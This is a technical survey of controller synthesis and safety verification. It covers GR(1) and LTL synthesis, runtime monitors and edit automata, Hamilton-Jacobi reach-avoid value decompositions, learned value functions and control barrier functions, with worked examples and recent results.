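Pnueli and Rosner's method translates the formula into an automaton and then solves the game on the automaton's states. The number of states can grow exponentially twice during the translation. First, each state has to record which parts of the formula must still come true, so a formula of length k may need about 2ᵏ states. Second, this automaton can be nondeterministic, and choosing the right transition may require knowing future inputs, which a controller cannot know. The method therefore makes the automaton deterministic by tracking sets of states instead of single states, which raises the count to roughly 2 to the power 2ᵏ. For k = 10, that number has more than 300 digits. Pnueli and Rosner also proved that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case. Bloem and colleagues write that this discouraged many practitioners from ever trying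 synthesis on a system of any size.

The GR(1) fragment avoids both steps, because the designer writes each requirement directly as an automaton that makes no guesses. The condition for winning then has the form

(infinitely often p₁ and … and infinitely often pₘ) → (infinitely often q₁ and … and infinitely often qₙ),

where the p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are the controller's goals. The controller works towards q₁, then q₂, and so on, and starts again after qₙ. It is excused if the environment stops fulfilling one of the p's for good.

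Pursuing the goals in turn works only where every goal stays within reach. A robot between two one-way doors can patrol either the east wing or the west wing for ever, but not both, so the algorithm has to consider all the goals together. The algorithm needs on the order of mnN² steps, where N is the number of states in the game and each step processes a whole set of states. Bloem and colleagues used it on a buffer design from IBM and on the arbiter for a standard on-chip bus. Earlier work had handled only toy examples such as lifts and traffic lights.

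If two GR(1) formulas have different assumptions, their conjunction is in general not a GR(1) formula, because GR(1) allows only one implication between "infinitely often" requirements.

Conjunction also increases N. To combine several automata, a tool builds their *product*, in which each state consists of one state from every automaton. In the shared-line example, the automaton for the first requirement has three states, "nothing owed", "grant owed" and "broken", and the automaton for the second has two, "intact" and "broken". Their product has six states, but the tool can merge all those that include "broken", which leaves three.

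The tool then works backwards from "broken". If a grant is owed, the environment can set the busy signal, after which both outputs lead to "broken", so the controller has already lost. If nothing is owed, the environment can force that losing state by sending a request, so the controller loses from the start. The joint safe set is empty, although every state except "broken" is safe in each separate automaton.

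Ten requirements with five states each have a product with up to 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states, and an eleventh would raise the limit to almost 49 million. Often far fewer states can occur, and recent tools are designed to avoid building the rest. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) presents a method for LTL on finite trajectories that first tests each requirement alone. If one is unrealisable, so is the conjunction, and the method can stop. If they all pass, the conjunction may still be unrealisable because the requirements can conflict, so the method adds them to the game one by one.

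*Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel, 2025) divides up the system being controlled. Its method combines a few components, removes states from which the goal is already out of reach, merges states whose differences don't matter to the rest of the system, and moves on to the next component. It cannot build a finished controller for each group of components without excluding some valid behaviour. A controller may delay a liveness goal for any finite number of steps, but no finite machine allows every such delay while ruling out endless delay. The method therefore leaves the liveness goals until the last step. Before then, it only keeps the system in states from which the goal is still achievable, which is a safety property and does have a most permissive controller.

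It outperformed the full product in 8 of 10 families of test problems and solved some problems up to about 1,000 times larger. It did worse on an air traffic problem, solving 20 of the 45 realisable cases, while the full product solved 35. It began that problem by combining height monitors that hardly interact, so the intermediate product grew almost to its maximum size.

SemML 2.0 builds the automaton piece by piece, using machine learning to predict which moves will win, and stops as soon as the explored part is enough to determine the winner. On 1,585 problems from the annual synthesis competition, with a limit of 30 minutes each, it decided realisability in 1,412 cases and produced a solution as a circuit in 1,375. Křetínský and colleagues report that every tool they compared solved the same 924 problems in under ten seconds, and that none solved another 128.

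In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), the language model GPT-5.5 reads a specification and writes either a circuit that satisfies it or a strategy by which the environment can make any circuit violate it. A model checker, a program that examines all possible runs, then either proves the answer correct or returns a run on which it fails. With up to two rounds of this feedback, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 competition problems, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt, the winner of the 2025 competition. With its reasoning switched off and no feedback, GPT-5.5 solved only 123.

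The model checker in this experiment splits the specification into parts, which is sound because a finished circuit satisfies a conjunction exactly when it satisfies every part. The parts interfere with each other only during the search for a circuit.

The same work also included tasks that required designs to serve any number of clients, a problem that no algorithm can solve in general. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on these tasks, but the checker could test only particular numbers of clients, so a pass does not prove that a design works for every number.

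### What a monitor can enforce

Security engineers often have to constrain a program that somebody else wrote, and they may only be able to monitor it as it runs. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can observe each step of a program and halt it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so it has to evaluate each run by itself. It cannot observe future steps, so it must not allow an unacceptable beginning, even if the program might correct it later. It also has to reject every bad run after finitely many steps.

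Schneider's example is the requirement that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second has no transition for sending, so the monitor halts any program that tries to send after reading. Similar automata now serve as shields for learned policies and mask the tokens that a language model may not generate.

Monitors of this kind are easy to combine. A series of them enforces the conjunction of their policies, because stopping a run early never breaks a safety property. But a monitor can be far too strict and still count as correct. For example, a monitor that immediately halts every program enforces all these policies.

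A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, "no user waits more than a minute for the printer" is a safety property because a violation can be detected after one minute, but the monitor cannot prevent the violation by halting the program, since time still passes. Basin and colleagues (2012) therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, much as Ramadge and Wonham distinguished controllable from uncontrollable events.

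*Edit automata* are monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert others. Schneider mentions a policy for online shops that no customer pays without receiving the goods. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to forbid payment before delivery, because the program might stop right after the payment. An edit automaton can hold back the payment until the goods are delivered and then release it. Edit automata can enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

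However, they no longer combine freely. Suppose one monitor inserts a message to a file's owner whenever the program reads the file, and another forbids all messages after a file has been read. If the forbidding monitor runs last, it blocks the message, so the owner is not notified. If it runs first, the other monitor sends the message anyway and violates the ban. The only way to satisfy both policies is to stop the program from reading files at all.

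Monitors of single runs also cannot exactly enforce some requirements, because these concern how runs relate to each other. *Non-interference*, for example, requires that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders see. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and prints a public one, and all four combinations can occur. Someone who sees the public bit cannot tell what the secret is. If a monitor removes the two runs in which the bits differ, the public bit reveals the secret, even though each remaining run was acceptable before. Schneider explains that whether information flows in one run depends partly on which values occur in other possible runs.

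Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of trajectories *hyperproperties*. Removing trajectories never breaks a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty, so adding a rule that forbids some behaviour can make a program leak information that it previously kept secret. Removing strings can likewise violate the nonblocking condition on supervisors, because it may eliminate the last way to finish a task.

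According to Schneider, monitors described as preventing information flow enforce a stricter policy. For example, banning all messages after a file has been read stops messages from leaking the file's contents, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

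## Reach-avoid sets in continuous systems: from differential games to exact decompositions, 2000 to 2026

The synthesis algorithms for circuits work backwards from "broken" through a finite list of states. A car or an aircraft has no such list, because its position and speed vary continuously. Around 2000, Claire Tomlin, John Lygeros, Shankar Sastry and other control engineers began to do the same backward calculation for continuous systems, using the theory of differential games that Rufus Isaacs had developed in the 1950s for pursuit and evasion. In a standard test case, which Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Tomlin used in 2005, two aircraft fly at the same altitude. One pilot tries to avoid a collision, under the worst-case assumption that the other is trying to cause one. A starting position that is safe under this assumption is safe whatever the other pilot does. Engineers call the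 method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the kind of equation it solves.

### Scores, games and grids

Two functions of the state describe a task. The target function r is positive inside the target, and the constraint function q is positive inside the permitted set. A trajectory x that starts at time t and has until time T then gets one of three scores:

- *Reach:* max over s of r(x(s)).
- *Avoid:* min over s of q(x(s)).
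- *Reach-avoid:* max over s of min{ r(x(s)), lowest q up to time s }.

These are robustness scores for "eventually", "always" and "until". In the reach-avoid score, the constraint lapses once the system has reached the target.

The value function is the score that results when the control input u and the disturbance d both play as well as they can. For a score J,

V[J](x, t) = inf over δ of sup over u of J,

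where δ is a strategy for the disturbance. The strategy may react to the control input so far, including the present one, but not to future inputs. If the value is positive, some control completes the task against every such strategy. If it is negative, the disturbance has a strategy that no control can beat. The reach-avoid set contains the states with a positive reach-avoid value.

To compute the value, a program lays a grid over the states and works backwards from the deadline. In discrete time, the reach-avoid update is

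V(x) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), max over u of min over d of V(next state) } }.

A robot moves along a corridor of four cells, with a target in cell 4 and a hole in cell 2. It can stay put or move one cell at a time, and there is no disturbance. Let r be 1 in cell 4 and −1 elsewhere, and let q be −1 in cell 2 and 1 elsewhere. At the deadline, only cell 4 has value 1. One step earlier, cell 3 does too, because the robot can step from it to the target. Cell 2 has a route to the target, but q keeps its value at −1. Cell 1 stays at −1 because its only route leads through the hole. The reach-avoid set is therefore cells 3 and 4.

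In continuous time the update becomes a partial differential equation:

min{ q − V, max{ r − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f } } = 0.

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, so ∇V · f is the rate at which the value changes as the state moves. The control pushes this rate up and the disturbance pushes it down.

The method needs a lot of memory and computation because its grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, five need 10 billion and six need a trillion. At eight bytes per point, that is 80 gigabytes for five variables and 8 terabytes for six. A common twelve-variable model of a drone would need 10²⁴ points. The program also has to update every point at every time step.

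### Leaking corners

Splitting the state into subsystems reduces the computation. If a system with six variables separates into two subsystems of three, a grid with 100 points per variable needs two million points instead of a trillion. Mo Chen, Sylvia Herbert, Tomlin and colleagues worked out in 2018 when a designer can recombine the subsystem results exactly. The difficult case is a conjunction in which the subsystems share a control input.

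The obvious way to recombine is to take the minimum of the separate values, but this can only err on the optimistic side. The proof takes two lines:

1. For every control and every disturbance strategy, min{J₁, J₂} ≤ J₁ and min{J₁, J₂} ≤ J₂.
2. Taking the best control and then the worst strategy on both sides preserves each inequality, so V[min{J₁, J₂}] ≤ min{ V[J₁], V[J₂] }.

The inequality is strict when no single sequence of actions can do as well on both requirements as separate sequences do on each. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) points this out for a target and an obstacle. The vehicle in front of the two walls was one such case.

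The combined calculation then classifies some unsafe states as safe. These states, which engineers call *leaking corners*, usually lie where the boundaries of two separate safe sets meet, because the system must act on both requirements at once there.

The earlier pair of quantities, which change at rates x₁ + u and x₂ − u and must both stay between −1 and 1, shows how such a leak grows. Each quantity on its own can stay in range from any permitted starting value, so the combined calculation classifies the whole square as safe. But u cancels out of the sum x₁ + x₂, so the sum grows by a factor of e per unit of time whatever the controller does. The sum cannot exceed 2 in size while both quantities are in range. A starting point in the square is therefore safe for a time T only if |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 2e⁻ᵀ, and a short calculation shows that this condition is also sufficient.

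For T = 0.1, the condition cuts two small triangles off the square, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), together about 1% of its area. For T = 1 it removes 40%, and for T = 3 it removes 90%. With no time limit, only the diagonal x₂ = −x₁ is safe.

In 2019, Donggun Lee, Chen and Tomlin proposed repairing this by locating the leaking corners and recomputing the value there using all the state variables. This saves the most computation when the leaks are small. In the example, it would save little by T = 3.

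### Dividing the task instead of the state

Recent work keeps the state whole and divides the task. It solves one part first and then uses that part's value function to define the target of the next. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, did this for two pairs of requirements. The first is to reach a target and *always* avoid the failure set, including after arrival. Its score is

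max over s of min{ r(x(s)), lowest q up to s, lowest q from s on }.

Actions after time s affect only the last term. The most they can make of it is the avoid value at the state x(s), written V_A(x(s)). Substituting this value leaves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a new target function,

r̃ = min{ r, V_A }.

Arriving at the target now counts only if the system can stay safe afterwards. The avoid value applies from the state the system has actually reached, so no term compares two incompatible plans.

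Drug dosing shows why the time after arrival matters. In *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) simulated a drug that passes from the blood to the kidneys. The patient needs a certain total exposure in the blood, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. A controller for the ordinary reach-avoid task raised the blood concentration quickly and met the exposure target, but the concentration in the kidneys later became toxic. Stopping the infusion once the target was met didn't help, because the drug already in the blood still had to leave through the kidneys. The controller with the new target function met both requirements.

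The second pair is to reach two targets in either order. Here the new target function is

r̃ = max{ min{r₁, V₂}, min{r₂, V₁} },

where V₁ and V₂ are the values for reaching each target alone. The system has to arrive at one target in a state from which it can still reach the other. The dosing paper applies this to two proteins that bind together into an inactive complex. A cell needs a high concentration of each at some point, but not necessarily at the same time. A controller that tried to raise both at once failed, whereas one based on r̃ succeeded by timing them separately.

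Sharpless, So and colleagues extended the rule to any number of targets. For a set S of targets still to be reached, the new target function is

r̃ = max over i in S of min{ rᵢ, V for S without i }.

This needs one value function for every non-empty subset of targets, or 2ᴺ − 1 for N targets. Ten targets need 1,023, far fewer than the 3,628,800 possible orders, because the controller only has to know which targets remain. Twenty targets need 1,048,575. If the constraint has to hold even after the last target, the avoid value adds one more function. If the designer fixes the order, ten targets need only ten value functions, but each still covers the full state, so the grid is as large as before.

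To keep visiting a charger and a depot forever, a robot has to reach the charger in a state from which it can reach the depot, and reach the depot in a state from which it can reach the charger, so the value function for each target depends on the other. The equations that define them have more than one solution, because a function that has the same very large negative value everywhere also satisfies them. Sharpless, So and colleagues therefore solve a slightly altered equation that has only one solution, and prove that this solution approaches the true value as the alteration shrinks.

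According to So and colleagues, these rules together cover a large fragment of LTL for systems without disturbances. A designer can combine any number of requirements of the forms "always q", "q until r" and "always (q until r)", as long as q and r are conditions on the present state. The fragment also allows OR, "next", and "until" formulas nested on the right-hand side of another "until". It has no general rule for AND between two arbitrary formulas, although rewriting often helps. It also restricts what can stand inside "always". For example, "whenever an order is open, the robot eventually visits the depot and after that eventually visits the customer" has no equivalent in the fragment.

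### What changes when there is a disturbance

The proof for "reach and always avoid" assumed that the controller could choose the later actions freely. With a disturbance, those actions form the second half of a game against it, and some rules that are exact without it become wrong.

For example, without a disturbance, a controller that must reach two targets can compute the value of each order and pick the better one at the start. The dosing paper gives a case with a disturbance where this fails. The disturbance alone moves a point along a line, at a speed of at most 1. Moving the point steadily down takes it through target 1 and then target 2, and moving it steadily up reverses the order. The disturbance can therefore prevent either order chosen at the start, but it cannot keep the point from reaching both targets. The formula for r̃ is still exact, because the order is fixed only when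 the system reaches the first target. Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert proved this exactness, and the corresponding result for "reach and always avoid", for continuous time with a deadline.

Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026), in *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a paper from August, found a more general condition. Suppose the system has to reach a target under a constraint q and then complete some later task with score J₀. The rule is to compute V[J₀], set r̃ = min{ r, V[J₀] }, and solve a reach-avoid problem. It is exact with a disturbance if, along every trajectory,

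min{ lowest q up to s, J₀ from time s on }

never increases as s gets later. In other words, postponing the later task must not make it easier.

This *monotonicity condition* holds when the later task is to reach more targets before a deadline, since starting later leaves less time. It also holds when the later task is to keep obeying the same constraint. For a sequence of targets, it holds if the constraints never get stricter. A robot that may enter a laboratory only after collecting goggles meets the condition. The condition can fail for a robot that must keep off the carpet after visiting the paint shop.

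The paper's counter-example again has a point that only the disturbance moves, at a velocity between −1 and 1. The point starts at x = 0 at time 0, and the task has two stages:

- *Stage 1:* be below 1.5 at some time between 1 and 2 (the early window), or below 2.75 at some time between 3 and 4 (the late window).
- *Stage 2:* be anywhere at all at some later time between 4 and 5. From the end of stage 1, however, an obstacle covers every position up to 1.5 between times 2 and 3.

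The obstacle matters only if the point completes stage 1 in the early window. By the late window it has gone.

This task succeeds whatever the disturbance does. If the point is below 2.75 at some time in the late window, it completes stage 1 then, and stage 2 follows automatically. Otherwise, it stays at or above 2.75 throughout the late window. Because of the speed limit, it was already at 1.75 or higher at time 2 and stayed above that until time 3, so it cleared the obstacle. Just after time 1 it was still below 1.5, since its position at time t is at most t, so it completed stage 1 in the early window.

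The rule nevertheless predicts failure. It counts an arrival in the early window only if stage 2 is guaranteed from there, which it is not, because the disturbance could still move the point down into the obstacle. If the disturbance instead moves the point up at full speed, the early window still does not count, and by time 3 the point is at x = 3, too high for the late window. Along this path r̃ is negative at every moment, so the reach-avoid value is negative.

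The error comes from counting two moves that the disturbance cannot combine. If the disturbance pushes the point into the obstacle, the point reaches 2.5 at most by time 3, so it falls into the late window. The true score is based on the best end for stage 1 in hindsight, whereas under the rule the choice must be made on arrival. The monotonicity condition fails here because stage 2 gets easier with time. For a point resting at 0, stage 2 is impossible if it begins at time 0, because the obstacle is in the way, but it succeeds if it begins at time 4.

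The rule can understate the value but never overstate it, because a controller that reaches a state with positive r̃ and then carries out the later task does complete the whole task. Taking the minimum of separate values is more dangerous because it can overstate the value.

### Either-or tasks and the generalised reach-avoid task

A disturbance also complicates OR. Without one, the value of "A or B" is the larger of the two individual values, because the controller can choose the better option. With a disturbance, the value of "A or B" can be higher than both. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, give an example with velocity u + d, where u lies between 0 and 1 and d between −1 and 1. A point starts at −2 and moves for four units of time. It succeeds if it enters the interval from −1 to 1 at any time,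 or if it ends below 1. The controller can't guarantee either requirement alone, because the disturbance can keep the point out of the interval with d = −1 or make it end at 2 or higher with d = 1. But the point has to cross the interval to end at 1 or higher, so it always satisfies at least one requirement.

The same paper defines a single task that covers such cases. In the *generalised reach-avoid task*, the system must either reach a target by time T or be in a given terminal set at time T, and it must obey a constraint until it does one or the other. With ℓ positive inside the terminal set, the score is

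max{ reach-avoid score, min{ ℓ(x(T)), lowest q up to T } }.

The differential equation is the same as for the ordinary reach-avoid task, and only the condition at the final time changes, to V(x, T) = min{ q, max{ r, ℓ } }. This formulation includes the older tasks as special cases: reaching, avoiding, reach-avoid, and being in a set at a fixed time, with or without a constraint on the way.

For example, a drone over water may meet a ten-second gust stronger than its motors. It must either stay within 9 metres of an antenna for the whole gust or reach a landing pad before it loses contact. From some positions, the drone can guarantee that it will do one or the other, but can't guarantee either one alone. A program that computed a separate value for each goal and took the larger would wrongly rule out these positions.

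The terminal set also lets a designer join tasks at a fixed time. In a warehouse example, robot A must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or robot B must reach it within 40, and they must not collide with each other or the walls. After 40 seconds, only A's deadline remains. The program first computes A's value for the last 20 seconds, uses it as ℓ at the 40-second mark, and then solves the first 40 seconds for both robots. In the simulation, B was too far away to meet its deadline and stood in A's path, so the computed controller moved B aside.

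### A correct value function can postpone a task for ever

A controller can fail at a task even when its value function correctly shows that the task is possible. At each step, the controller usually picks an action that keeps the best achievable score as high as possible. In a counterexample from So and colleagues, there are two states, 0 and 1, each action sets the next state, and the task is to reach state 1 eventually. From state 0, going to 1 gives a best achievable score of 1, and so does staying at 0, because the controller can still go to 1 on the next step. A controller that always breaks this tie by staying never reaches state 1 and scores 0.

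They fix this by imposing a deadline. The controller finds the shortest time in which it can still achieve the best score, then maximises the score within the time remaining. In the example, the shortest time is one step, so staying is no longer among the best actions. When the controller reaches the target, it switches to the policy for the rest of the formula. For tasks that repeat forever, it cycles through the goals in a fixed order.

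Such a history-dependent policy has to keep track of how much time is left or the lowest constraint score so far, although So and colleagues also give a version that stores only whether the switch has happened. For a pair of requirements, the dual-objective paper proves that storing two numbers is enough, so more information about the past cannot improve the result. For "reach and always avoid", these numbers are the best target score and the worst constraint score so far.

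The same value function can serve as a safety filter for a whole formula. The filter replaces an action only if the best score still achievable afterwards, given the history, is below zero. This keeps the task possible at every step, but the two-state example shows that a task can stay possible forever without being done. For this reason, So and colleagues can guarantee completion only if the formula has no "until" or every "until" in it has a deadline.

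They tried the filter in a simulated grid world with two agents. The agents had to stay exactly two cells apart while they collected gear and a key, reached a worksite, and kept returning to the wood and the saw. The policy being filtered instead sent one agent for coffee or tea. The pair still completed the task with the full filter, but with a safety-only filter they blocked each other and stopped making progress.

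In the drone flights mentioned earlier, the supervised policy sent the drone straight to a worksite, bypassing the key, the wood and the saw. The drone satisfied its specification only with the full filter. So and colleagues present these flights as a demonstration and do not report the number of trials. The task also included an "again and again" requirement with no deadline, so the guarantee does not apply to this task, and no finite flight could fully confirm that the requirement was met.

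### Learned value functions

For systems with dozens of variables, a neural network has to replace the grid. The dual-objective paper trains its networks with a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps from its own rollouts. Separate networks learn the simple tasks and the combined task at the same time. The rollouts for the simple tasks start from states that the combined policy visits, because otherwise the network for "avoid" might become accurate only in a safe region far from the target.

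Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues tested their method on a one-legged hopper, an F-16 aircraft, a robot in a standard safety benchmark and a simulated running cheetah. They compared it with ten others across 1,000 trajectories, including several that add penalties for constraint violations to an ordinary reward. Their method came first or second in every task. Most of the others often met one of the two requirements, but few met both, especially on the harder machines.

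They also added random noise to the cheetah's motion. On "reach and always avoid", the method's best success rate was 8 to 22% above the runner-up's when noise was moderate or lower, but all methods did equally badly at the highest noise level. On the task with two targets, the method led by more than 30% at every noise level except one, where it led by more than 15%.

The method for longer formulas, VDPPO, uses one network for all the value functions and another for all the policies, with an extra input that identifies which part of the task is active. Sharpless, So and colleagues compared it with four alternatives: a method that adds an automaton's state to the system's state, a planner that samples many action sequences, PPO with the robustness score as its reward, and PPO with memory. Each result covered 256 starting conditions.

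On a simple moving point, VDPPO did best at reaching targets in either any order or a fixed order, and it reliably reached up to 128 in a fixed order. Reaching 128 targets in any order would need more than 10³⁸ value functions, and the automaton method has the same exponential growth. VDPPO also had by far the highest success rate on herding (30 state variables), package delivery (18) and a robot arm with a cube and a drawer (39).

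Two of these tasks also ran on real machines. In one, a small drone and a four-legged robot herded three other drones through a narrow gap. The herding drone flew through the gap to fetch the three drones, while the slower robot waited on the far side and then kept them from spreading out. Nobody had programmed this division of labour. In the other task, two drones delivered to targets that jumped to a new place after each visit, and returned to the four-legged robot for supplies. The robot could move only in a central area where the drones were not allowed to fly, so it moved along the edge to meet them.

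The networks behind these results only estimate the value function, so they don't prove which starting states are safe, as an exact value function would. The decompositions also carry errors from one value function into the next. Suppose the true avoid value at a landing spot is −0.2, but the network estimates 0.1. If r there is 0.3, the new target function is 0.1 instead of −0.2, and the controller counts the landing as a success even though a crash is then unavoidable. In a chain of value functions, each with a fitting error of at most ε, the errors can add up to Nε after N targets. For 128 targets and an error of 0.01 each, that is 1.28, enough to change the sign of a score that runs from −1 to 1. The dosing paper also warns that a controller may switch stages at the wrong moment, because it decides when to switch by comparing estimated values.

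Discounting introduces another error. To make training converge, both learning methods replace the reach-avoid update with

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ r, q } + γ min{ q, max{ r, V(next state) } },

where γ is slightly below 1. In the two-state example this breaks the tie, because the discounted score is now lower for staying than for going. But it also lowers the value of distant targets. If r is 1 at the target and −1 elsewhere, and no constraint interferes, a state n steps away gets the value 2γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is negative from 69 steps on, although the target is within reach. The true sign returns only as γ approaches 1.

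The formulas do not hold when the dynamics are random, because the average of a minimum or maximum is generally not the minimum or maximum of the averages. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a robot scores 1 on its first requirement and −1 on its second, or the reverse. Each requirement has an average score of 0, but the conjunction takes the lower of the two scores, so its average is −1. Sharpless, So and colleagues note that with random dynamics all their equalities become inequalities. The noise tests on the cheetah suggest that the learned policies can still work well, although the proofs no longer apply.

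No one can check the largest of these networks against an exact solution either. The robot arm has 39 variables, so even a grid with two points per variable would have about 550 billion points.

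## Barrier functions, and what to do when several conflict, 2014 to 2026

For machines with dozens of state variables, engineers can only estimate a value function, and many don't use one. Instead, they write a simpler function h of the state, usually by hand, and prove that the controller can always keep h from falling below zero. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada introduced these *control barrier functions* in their present form in 2014, with adaptive cruise control as the example. The states with h ≥ 0 usually cover only part of the safe set but, as Wang and colleagues note, a barrier function written as a formula takes almost no computation to evaluate, though limits on the control input make a valid one harder to find.

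### A single barrier function

The method applies to systems with dynamics of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, which includes most vehicles and robots. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state where h ≥ 0, some available input u satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and the gain α is a positive constant. The inequality lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If the controller always satisfies it, h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

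Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, and the controller sets its speed u. If h is the distance to the wall, then ḣ = −u and the inequality becomes u ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, but only up to 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. A larger α lets the robot brake later and harder.

To turn the inequality into a safety filter, a computer solves a small optimisation problem at every control step:

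minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

The solution is the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. The problem is a *quadratic program*, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. Computers solve such problems very quickly. A filter that switches to a fallback policy only at the edge of the safe set interferes less often, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can make the control switch rapidly back and forth.

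When the input sets an acceleration and the requirement concerns a position, the input has no immediate effect on ḣ. Designers therefore define a second function, ψ = ḣ + αh, and apply the same kind of inequality to ψ. As long as ψ stays non-negative, so does h.

### Several inequalities at once

To enforce several requirements, a designer can give the quadratic program one inequality for each. But Molnar and Ames (2023) point out in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications* that the program may then have no solution, even if each inequality can be satisfied on its own.

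This happens to the vehicle in front of the two walls. Let τ = 1 − x be the time until it reaches them, and u its sideways speed.

- h_A = y + τ − 0.5 is non-negative if the vehicle can still pass above wall A, at y ≥ 0.5.
- h_B = −y + τ − 0.5 is non-negative if it can still pass below wall B, at y ≤ −0.5.

Since τ falls at a rate of 1, ḣ_A = u − 1 and ḣ_B = −u − 1. Steering up at full speed always satisfies the inequality for h_A, and steering down at full speed always satisfies the one for h_B, so each function is a valid barrier. At y = 0 both equal h = τ − 0.5, and the inequalities become

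u ≥ 1 − αh and u ≤ −(1 − αh).

No u satisfies both constraints once αh falls below 1, which happens at x = −0.5 with α = 1 and at x = 0.4 with α = 10. Both points are too late, because a collision is unavoidable once the vehicle passes x = −1. With a gain α of 2/3 or less, the program becomes infeasible early enough for another controller to steer around both walls. But a designer who looks at only one wall has no reason to choose such a low gain.

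### One function for the whole list

Another approach is to combine the requirements into a single barrier function. *Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016) combined barriers with AND and OR so that a team of robots could stay connected without colliding. Paul Glotfelter, Jorge Cortés and Magnus Egerstedt then developed a theory that uses the minimum for AND, the maximum for OR and a change of sign for NOT, as robustness scores do.

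The minimum has a corner wherever two of the functions are equal, so it has no single rate of change there. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives an example in which enforcing the inequality for only one of the tied functions does not keep the system safe. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) notes that this difficulty does not arise in discrete time, because the controller compares values at successive steps instead of using a rate of change.

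Molnar and Ames round off the corners instead. Their smooth minimum of N functions is

h = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κhᵢ).

The smooth minimum of N barrier functions, with smoothing parameter κ, never exceeds the true minimum and is at most ln N / κ below it, which is 0.14 for four functions and κ = 10. Its rate of change is a weighted average of the individual rates, with most of the weight on the functions closest to zero. A larger κ gives a closer approximation but sharper turns. Functions in very different units need rescaling first because the smooth minimum uses exponentials.

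For OR they use the corresponding smooth maximum, which overestimates the true maximum, so they subtract a buffer. In one simulation, a rectangular robot had to pass a rectangular obstacle by staying left of it, right of it, above it or below it. With κ = 2 and a buffer of ln 2 / κ, the robot reached its goal safely. With the exact maximum, its velocity command jumped at the corner, and real motors may not be able to follow such a jump.

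The method also handles nested formulas. It replaces each hᵢ with Hᵢ = exp(κhᵢ), then adds the H's for OR and takes the reciprocal of the sum of their reciprocals for AND. Before the buffer is applied, the combined function is (ln H)/κ, where H is the final result. For three rectangular obstacles, each of which can be passed on any of its four sides, with κ = 10 and a buffer just large enough to prevent overestimates, the function falls below the exact value by at most (ln 3 + ln 4)/10, or about 0.25.

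Combining the functions does not remove a conflict between them. At y = 0, the smooth minimum of h_A and h_B falls at a rate of 1 whatever the vehicle does, because steering raises one function as fast as it lowers the other. With κ = 10 and α = 1, the single inequality becomes impossible to satisfy at h = 1.07, slightly earlier than the original pair did.

The smooth maximum can create a conflict where none existed. To avoid both walls, the vehicle must pass above both or below both, so the joint safe set consists of the states where the larger of y + τ − 2 and −y + τ − 2 is non-negative. At y = 0 the two are equal, and the smooth maximum again falls at a rate of 1 whatever the vehicle does. With α = 1 the inequality fails from x = −2 onwards, although the vehicle could still pass above or below both walls until x = −1. *Learning Performance-oriented Control Barrier Functions Under Complex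 Safety Constraints and Limited Actuation* (Manda, Chen and Fazlyab, 2024) therefore uses the smoothed function only as a starting point and trains a neural network to learn how much to subtract from it.

*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids smoothing by putting the functions on the diagonal of a matrix. This keeps the exact set for both AND and OR. In general, the filter then has to solve a semidefinite program, a harder kind of optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

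### Checking that barriers are compatible

Barriers are *compatible* in a state if one input satisfies all their inequalities. Each inequality has the form aᵢ + bᵢ·u ≥ 0, where bᵢ is the direction in which requirement i pushes the input. Molnar and Ames prove that, without limits on the input, the inequalities have a common solution exactly when

Σ λᵢbᵢ = 0 implies Σ λᵢaᵢ ≥ 0, for all weights λᵢ ≥ 0.

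In other words, there must be enough slack wherever the pushes can cancel. For the two walls, the pushes are +1 and −1, which cancel with equal weights, so the test requires α(h_A + h_B) ≥ 2, or α(2τ − 1) ≥ 2. This condition does not involve y, so the two inequalities conflict at the same moment on every path.

The requirements have to pass this test in every state the system may visit. One way to ensure this is to find a class of requirements that always passes. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) does this for upper and lower limits on several outputs, such as a drone's height and tilt. The paper assumes that the system has as many inputs as outputs and that the inputs can steer each output independently. The only pushes that cancel are then those from the upper and lower limits on the same output, and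 they leave slack proportional to the gap between the limits. The inequalities are therefore always compatible, and the filter has an explicit formula that varies continuously with the state.

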